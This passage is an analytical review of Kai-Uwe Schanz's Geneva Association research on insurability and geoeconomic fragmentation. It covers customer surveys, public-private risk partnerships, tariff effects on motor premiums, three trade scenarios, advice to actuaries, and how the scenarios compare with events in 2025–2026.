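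The slides give no reason for the better climate rating, but the change of label from "climate change" to "climate risks" may explain part of it. The new table adds geopolitical risk and both kinds of pandemic risk, with business interruption again rated worse than deaths and illness.

Neither table rates AI as a risk. The 2023 report names AI as a subject on which people's beliefs diverge, and describes machine learning as a tool for spotting cyber threats and pricing cyber policies. In the 2025 talk, Schanz listed AI among the technologies that insurers use, for instance to automate underwriting and claims. The Association has since studied generative AI as a risk in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, in which Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) thank Schanz among the contributors. They found that more than 90% of 600 business respondents wanted cover, but that potentially large losses and the difficulty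 of checking how firms manage the risk make it hard to insure.

### What insurers could do, and what customers want

Schanz proposes three responses to risks that insurers struggle to cover: extra services, products that promote sustainable development, and partnerships with governments. The Association's 2023 survey tested demand for all three. It sampled about 5,400 insured private customers and 600 insured businesses with up to 250 employees, spread evenly over six countries. With only about 100 businesses per country, a national result of 50% for businesses could be off by ten points through chance alone.

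The services include assessing a customer's risks, preventing losses and helping after an accident. Schanz cites research linking policies that reward safe driving to a 50% lower risk of fatal accidents, and health programmes for high-risk patients to 20% fewer doctor and emergency room visits. Both results concern motor and health insurance, where pooling already works well, so they don't show that services can make systemic risks easier to insure.

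More than 80% of customers were interested in such services, but only about 30–50% used them. Schanz sees potential in that gap. But respondents to this survey, too, were asked about their interest without being given a price, and they could count as interested by choosing just one service from a list. More than half of private customers in China said they would pay higher premiums for the services, but only 10–20% said so elsewhere. Price, trust and customer service mattered more than these services when customers chose an insurer. Schanz accepts that the influence of extra services on purchases "should not be overestimated".

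Demand is weaker still for sustainable products, such as cover for electric vehicles and discounts for customers who repair things instead of replacing them. Both private and business customers ranked an insurer's sustainability efforts last among their reasons for choosing it. Besides selling such products, insurers can invest their assets in climate technology. But the report's list of sustainable practices also includes fraud detection and pricing by risk, which insurers would do anyway. According to a footnote, many of the underwriting practices are business as usual.

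Partnerships deal more directly with losses that are too large for insurers. The report describes three types:

- **Sharing costs among policyholders.** Under Britain's Flood Re, a levy on all home insurers keeps cover affordable for houses at high risk of flooding.
- **Moving the risk to the state.** Insurers sell and service the policies, but pass the premiums to a body with a government guarantee. The report's example is Pool Re, which covers terrorism in Britain.
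- **Combining the two.** The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation takes some of the risk off the market and redistributes the rest.

Investors can also take on some risk through securities that lose value when a disaster strikes. At the end of 2022 they provided USD 96 billion of capacity, mainly for natural catastrophes. For the most systemic risks, Schanz considers an uncapped or very high government guarantee essential, with insurers selling policies, assessing risks and handling claims.

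In every country, at least two-thirds of businesses wanted their government to work more with insurers to make cover affordable and available, and most private customers agreed. But China was the only country where most private customers supported using taxpayers' money for this. Almost 90% of businesses there supported it, compared with 40–50% elsewhere. An uncapped guarantee puts taxpayers' money at risk, and Schanz acknowledges that such partnerships would have to be smaller if voters share these views. But even without a guarantee, taxpayers may have to pay for relief after a disaster, as they did in 2020.

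## Insurance in a fragmenting world economy

Reinsurers can pool storm risk in one country with earthquake risk in another only while premiums, claims payments and capital can cross borders. In *Insurance in a Fragmented World Economy*, Schanz (2025) examines what happens to insurers when governments restrict these flows. He uses the International Monetary Fund's definition of geoeconomic fragmentation, "a policy-driven reversal of global economic integration". The Geneva Association (2025) released the report on 15 January, five days before Donald Trump began his second term as US president.

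The report's economic figures come from published studies. For the effects on insurers, Schanz relied heavily on interviews with the two chief executives who sponsored the report and 15 other people, 12 of them from insurance groups or Lloyd's. That part of the report is therefore based more on informed opinion than on measurement.

### Trade, investment and growth

Globalisation has stalled more than it has reversed. Cross-border flows of goods, services and capital are at about the same share of world output as around 2000, according to Goldberg and Reed. But foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad, fell from over 5% of world output to less than 3% after the 2008 financial crisis and is now about 2%, according to IMF figures. Trade between the United States and China fell by about 15% during their tariff dispute and the pandemic, then reached a record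 in 2022, according to US Census data. McKinsey estimates that nearly 20% of the world's goods trade is between geopolitically distant countries.

The forecasts of lost output come from models:

- The IMF puts the loss from trade barriers at up to 7% of world output.
- Goes and Bekkers add restrictions on technology, which raise the loss to as much as 12% in some countries.
- Cerdeiro and colleagues estimate that technology restrictions alone could cost countries with large technology sectors up to 5%.
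- Barriers to foreign direct investment between blocs could cost the world about 2%, again according to the IMF.

The 7% and 12% figures are the top of their ranges, and the 7% assumes two blocs with no trade or investment between them. Both figures compare the level of output with a ten-year forecast, but the report's foreword and executive summary wrongly present them as cuts in GDP *growth*. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, ending the decade 7% below forecast would mean growing by about 2.3% a year.

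The consultancy EY modelled a scenario closer to actual policy, with a 60% US tariff on Chinese goods, a 10% tariff on goods from all other countries, and retaliation. US output would be about 2.5% (USD 800 billion) lower by the end of 2026. World growth would be 0.5 percentage points lower in 2025 and 0.9 points in 2026. The poorest fifth of American households would lose 1.6% of their disposable income, and the richest fifth 0.7%.

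Lower incomes reduce demand for insurance, especially life insurance, which many households treat as optional. In research covering 90 countries, a 1% fall in income reduced demand for non-life insurance by about 1% and for life insurance by up to almost 2%, depending on how rich the country was.

### From a tariff to a motor premium

Tariffs also make claims more expensive. Schanz cites Handley and colleagues, who found that American buyers bore the full cost of the 2018–2019 tariffs on Chinese goods. He doesn't show how this affects a particular kind of insurance policy, but motor insurance is a simple example.

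Suppose an American insurer charges USD 1,000 for a year's motor cover. It expects to spend USD 700 on claims and USD 250 on its own costs, which leaves a profit of USD 50. About USD 100 of the claims money pays for imported parts. A 25% tariff, passed on in full, adds USD 25 to claims and halves the profit. American parts makers face less competition as a result, so they may raise their prices. If another USD 100 of the claims money pays for American parts and their price rises by 10%, the profit falls to USD 15.

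The insurer cannot change the price of policies it has already sold. At renewal it needs another USD 35 per customer, a rise of 3.5%, to restore its profit. The effect would be smaller if importers or garages accepted lower margins.

In January 2025, Schanz placed personal motor insurance among the lines that fragmentation affects only indirectly, through growth and inflation. In an August talk to the Swiss actuaries, he listed US motor and property insurance among those it affects directly. The change makes sense, since a tariff on car parts or building materials raises repair bills even if the rest of the economy is unharmed.

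### Fewer places to spread risk

Barriers to capital raise the cost of insurance in a different way. Suppose a reinsurer covers USD 1 billion of storm losses in one country and USD 1 billion of earthquake losses in another, and each disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Both would happen in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average, so USD 1 billion of capital is almost always enough. If new rules stop the reinsurer from moving money between the two countries, it needs USD 1 billion in each. If investors want an 8% return, as in the lockdown example, the second billion costs USD 80 million a year, four times the expected annual losses of USD 20 million.

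With fewer markets open to them, insurers also hold more investments that could fall in value together. Thomas Seidl of Allianz, one of the interviewees, considered the direct effects of fragmentation manageable so far and thought turbulence in financial markets might matter far more.

Diverging rules add administrative costs, because an insurer that operates in several blocs may need separate products, reporting systems and data storage for each. Governments could also favour domestic insurers through taxes or licences, or seize foreign subsidiaries. Schanz treats these measures as a future risk. He says in a footnote to his report that no major protectionist moves of this kind had yet occurred in insurance, and that China had lifted its limits on foreign ownership of insurers in 2021.

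Finally, governments that distrust each other cooperate less on climate change, disease surveillance and cybercrime, areas where insurers already struggle to cover systemic risks. The argument is reasonable, but Schanz does not estimate how far cooperation would fall or how much claims would rise as a result.

### Openings in political risk and trade credit

Schanz also expects fragmentation to increase demand for some types of cover. Political risk insurance pays when, for example, a government seizes a company's foreign factory or stops the company from taking money out of the country. Trade credit insurance covers exporters whose customers fail to pay. Companies worry more about both problems when states use trade as a weapon. In a survey by the broker WTW, 69% of multinational companies said that geopolitical events had disrupted their supply chains.

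Higher demand benefits insurers only if premiums rise by more than claims. The conditions that lead exporters to buy credit insurance also push their customers into insolvency, and Schanz expects small and medium-sized firms to be hit hardest. The report's case study, by Runhuan Feng of Tsinghua University, shows how the opportunity can disappear. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it seized foreign-leased aircraft, and the price of aviation war cover rose by about 200%. But insurers have issued few new political risk or credit policies in Russia, Ukraine or Belarus since February 2022. The best market for such policies is therefore probably in countries where companies are nervous but a crisis has not yet begun.

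New factories and power plants are a safer source of business, and government subsidies for chipmaking and renewable energy mean more of them to insure. Swiss Re expects companies that move production home or to friendly countries to generate more than USD 30 billion in extra commercial premiums over five years. That is small compared with the roughly USD 1.5 trillion the Association estimates the industry pays in property and casualty claims every year.

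### Three scenarios

Schanz considers exacerbation the most likely of his three scenarios because of Trump's stated plans. He gives regionalisation a significant chance, since the main trading partners might strike deals to avoid a trade war. He considers bifurcation a remote possibility.

| Scenario | World economy | Commercial insurance | Advice to insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regionalisation | The US and Europe cut selected ties with China, while trade with non-aligned countries such as India and Brazil grows | More need for political risk, supply chain and trade credit cover | Use up-to-date political information to price risks, and expand in regions that gain trade |
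| Exacerbation | Tariffs and export controls lead to repeated retaliation, but non-aligned countries keep some of their role | More demand for cover against trade disruption, with higher prices and stricter terms for exposed industries | Reassess risks continually, keep capital easy to move and invest defensively |
| Bifurcation | Two hostile blocs trade little with each other, and no country can stay neutral | Business concentrates on infrastructure, energy and manufacturing within one bloc, and losses become more correlated | Limit exposure to closely connected industries, use reinsurance and invest in sectors with government support |

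The scenarios include little about retail customers. By the report's general reasoning, households would be worse off in each successive scenario. Regionalisation would raise some prices, exacerbation would also raise repair bills and premiums, and bifurcation would reduce incomes the most, which would hurt life insurance in particular. Schanz advises insurers on which products to sell and where to put capital, but he does not discuss how to keep cover affordable for the low-income households in his inclusion research. Judging by EY's figures, tariffs would probably hit those households hardest.

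Schanz suggests that under bifurcation, insurers could pass some of their concentrated risk to reinsurers, assuming reinsurers could still operate to some extent in both blocs, as they did in the Cold War. This assumption is hopeful, given that Western governments moved to shut Russian aviation out of their insurance and reinsurance markets after the invasion, according to Feng's case study. If they did the same to a whole bloc, reinsurance would become scarce when insurers most needed it.

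### Consequences for actuaries

Actuaries calculate premiums and the reserves insurers need for future claims, mostly from past data. In *Preserving and Expanding the Role of Insurance in a Fragmented Global Economy* (2025), Schanz and Carlos Arocha, an actuary and consultant, warn actuaries that old assumptions about trade flows and supply chains no longer hold.

They advise actuaries to revise their assumptions about inflation, investment returns and how many customers will cancel policies, and to allow for more concentrated losses in their models. For regionalisation, they recommend flexible pricing based on current political data. For exacerbation, they put more weight on stress tests, which estimate an insurer's losses in a severe but plausible event. For bifurcation, they put more weight on separate, detailed models of each bloc.

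The article identifies the assumptions at risk but offers no method for replacing them. An actuary may learn from political news that expropriation has become more likely in a country, but not whether the annual chance has risen from 1% to 2% or to 5%. For a USD 100 million factory, the expected annual loss would be USD 2 million at 2% and USD 5 million at 5%. The article also locates inflationary pressure mainly in developing economies, whereas Schanz's slides from a month later place it in the United States.

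### Correlated losses and insurability

In his August 2025 talk, Schanz rated geopolitical and geoeconomic risks "highly problematic" on one of Berliner's criteria, the randomness and independence of losses. In the same slide's heading, he listed correlation as one of the "potential game-stoppers" for insurability, but he concluded that the new geoeconomic order "does not pose fundamental obstacles to insurability".

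The rating concerns geopolitical events as a risk to insure, and one war or set of sanctions can cause losses on thousands of policies at once. The conclusion is compatible with that rating if it is read as a claim about insurance in general. A trade war makes car repairs more expensive, but it doesn't cause many drivers to crash at the same time. Most motor, home and life risks would remain insurable at a higher price.

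Insurance history supports this reading. In a contribution to the January report, W. Jean Kwon of St. John's University describes how insurers in the era of the world wars removed war risks from standard policies and covered them separately. This kept ordinary insurance available, but customers had no war cover unless they could find and afford a special policy. The obstacle therefore remained for war risk, which Schanz rated as highly problematic.

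His conclusion is harder to defend for very large natural disasters, because insuring them depends on capital from many countries. According to CIR Magazine's *Global fragmentation could leave peak risks uninsurable*, the Swiss Re Institute and the broker network Brokerslink warned that restrictions on capital flows could make some of the largest risks uninsurable. "No fundamental obstacles" is therefore a fair summary for regionalisation and probably for exacerbation, but not for bifurcation.

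### The scenarios against 2025 and 2026

Schanz was right about the direction of US trade policy. By August 2025 he could show the actuaries data from the Budget Lab at Yale that put US import tariffs back at levels last seen in the early 1930s. Such tariffs fit the exacerbation scenario better than the regionalisation scenario. But Schanz attached no tariff rate or trade volume to either scenario, and non-aligned countries keep trading in both, so distinguishing them is a matter of judgement.

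The damage to insurers was slower to appear. According to CLM, a claims-industry association, the supervisors' *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026) describes insurers' solvency and profitability as relatively stable in 2025. Swiss Re's *World Insurance SIGMA 2/2026* (2026) estimates that world premiums grew 3.9% after inflation in 2025 and forecasts growth of 1.3% for 2026. Tariffs explain only part of that slowdown. Allianz (2026) describes the Iran war as a major supply shock that disrupted energy markets and trade, and expects world economic growth to slow to 2.6%.

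Schanz's scenarios treat a major conflict mainly as a possible trigger for bifurcation, but the Iran war raised costs without dividing the world into two blocs. The scenarios also leave out investment in AI, data centres, energy and advanced manufacturing, which Swiss Re finds is offsetting much of the shock. Swiss Re also finds that booming semiconductor shipments have more than made up for higher oil prices at Asia's major exporters. Fragmentation has not faded, however. Petra Hielkema, who chairs the EU's insurance supervisor, calls it "a defining feature of the global economy" in *From fragmentation to emerging risks* (2026).

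The Association has also published a lightly edited version of Schanz's report. It too is dated January 2025 and credited to him, and its executive summary has minor wording changes but the same figures and ranking of scenarios. On 16 September 2026, the Geneva Association announced a new report under the headline "Financial fragmentation could amplify shocks across global insurance markets". Its subject is close to that of Schanz's report, but the announcement's listing gives no author, so there is no basis for crediting the new report to him.
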